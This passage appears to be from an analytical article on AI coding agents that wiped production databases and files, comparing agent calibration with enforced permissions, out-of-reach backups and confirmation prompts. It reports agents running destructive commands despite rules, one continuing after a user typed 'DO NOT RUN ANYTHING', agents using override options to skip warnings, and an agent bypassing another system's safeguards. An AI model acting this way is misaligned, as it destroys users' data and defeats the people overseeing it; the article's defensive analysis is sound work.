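| Case | Assumption behind the action | What was true | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The volume belonged only to staging | It held production data | Look up what used the volume |
| July | The shadow database was disposable | It was the live database | Compare the two addresses |
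| September | The mirror contained ordinary folders | 614 of them led to live files | Search for junctions before deleting |

An agent has a reason to check such an assumption if it knows it is only 80% sure, but not if it is wrongly 99% sure. In Barkan's contract experiment, the models' decisions were largely consistent with their estimates. If the same is true of deletions, more accurate estimates should lead to better decisions.

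Supporters of calibration can also point out that agents have to delete things to be useful. Removing the old mirror was part of the job in September, and a ban on deletion would have blocked the 7,332 deletions the developer wanted along with the 48,218 they didn't. Permissions apply to whole kinds of action, but an agent using judgment can in principle tell a good deletion from a bad one. No administrator will foresee every dangerous combination of commands, links and settings, so some of the protection has to come from the agent.

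But this argument holds only if the agent's estimates discriminate well in addition to being calibrated, because the agent has to single out the few deletions that need checking. On patches, the best AUROCs in Kaddour's study were below 0.7. Accurate estimates also wouldn't help if the agent never estimated the relevant risk. The name of a comparison command, for example, wouldn't prompt it to estimate the chance of erasing a database.

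### The case for limits that ignore confidence

The alternative is to reduce the loss so that the agent's confidence matters less. The earlier model, which states 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time, loses an average of $1.10B$ per action when each mistake loses $20B$. If a backup reduces that loss to $B$, the same model, just as overconfident, gains an average of $0.90B-0.10B=0.80B$ per action.

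Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands, and it ran one anyway. Crane argues that such instructions are advice to the model, so the systems the agent uses have to enforce them. He cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

Madden blames such accidents on the tools rather than the agents. He thinks warnings don't help much because the error message often names the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. Older versions of Prisma suggested wiping the database when something went wrong. Prisma later blocked agents from running its most destructive commands without a person's consent, but Madden considers that insufficient. The new version, Prisma 8, has no command to reset a database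 and no shadow database.

The proposals from Madden, Abdelwahab and Crane address the actual causes, although Madden and Abdelwahab are promoting their companies' products and Crane had reasons to blame his suppliers. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Without a shadow database, the July command would have had nothing to empty. In September, an account that could write to the mirror but not to the live project would have stopped the script at the first junction.

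Backups have to be out of the agent's reach as well. PocketOS's visible backups were deleted along with the volume, and in September the script deleted the folder that contained the project's history. PocketOS recovered from copies that its own token apparently couldn't delete. Even then, recovery took days, and a backup can't undo every kind of harm, such as a sent email or the loss of bookings made since the last copy.

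Limits on agents have gaps too. Madden admits that no tool can stop an agent with a database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. People give agents those credentials because it is convenient, especially on small projects. Railway also had tests for this kind of behavior, according to its chief executive's first reply to Crane. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but Cursor's agent bypassed Railway's agent and sent its command straight to Railway's servers.

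### What it costs to ask

Confirmation before an irreversible step looks like an obvious compromise, but every question takes up someone's time. Let $k$ be the cost of asking, and suppose the person approves every good action and stops a share $d$ of the bad ones. Asking is better than simply acting when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L>k$$

Suppose an action has a 97% chance of being safe, the loss if it goes wrong is $20B$, the loss from stopping to ask a question is $0.1B$, and an attentive person stops 90% of bad actions. Asking then reduces the expected loss from a bad action by $0.03\times0.9\times20B=0.54B$, which is more than $0.1B$, so the agent should ask. If a bad action would lose only $B$, the reduction would be $0.027B$, and the agent should not ask.

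But $d$ doesn't stay at 90%. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and asks about each one, at 30 seconds per question, the developer spends 100 minutes a day approving commands, nearly all of them harmless. If the developer starts clicking "yes" without reading and $d$ drops to 10%, the left side falls to 0.06, and even the question about the dangerous action is no longer worth asking. Some people stop answering altogether, and a reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report wrote that many new users set their agents to confirm everything automatically.

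If only five of the 200 commands are irreversible, asking about those takes two and a half minutes, but it is hard to identify which five they are. Having the agent identify them brings back the original problem, because an agent that puts the chance of safety at 99.8% instead of 97% gets 0.036 on the left side and doesn't ask. For losses this large, it is safer for the tool or the developer to decide which types of action require asking. Calibration is then most useful for the many smaller decisions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether to check an uncertain assumption before editing a file.

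The person also has to be able to see what they are approving. A developer asked to approve the July command, a comparison between two versions of a database, might well have said yes without noticing the address in the shadow field. Prisma 8 labels each planned change to the database's structure by type, including "destructive". Its command for updating a development database stops if data would be lost and lists the operations that would cause the loss. An agent can still accept that list by setting an option, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or an email to a person.
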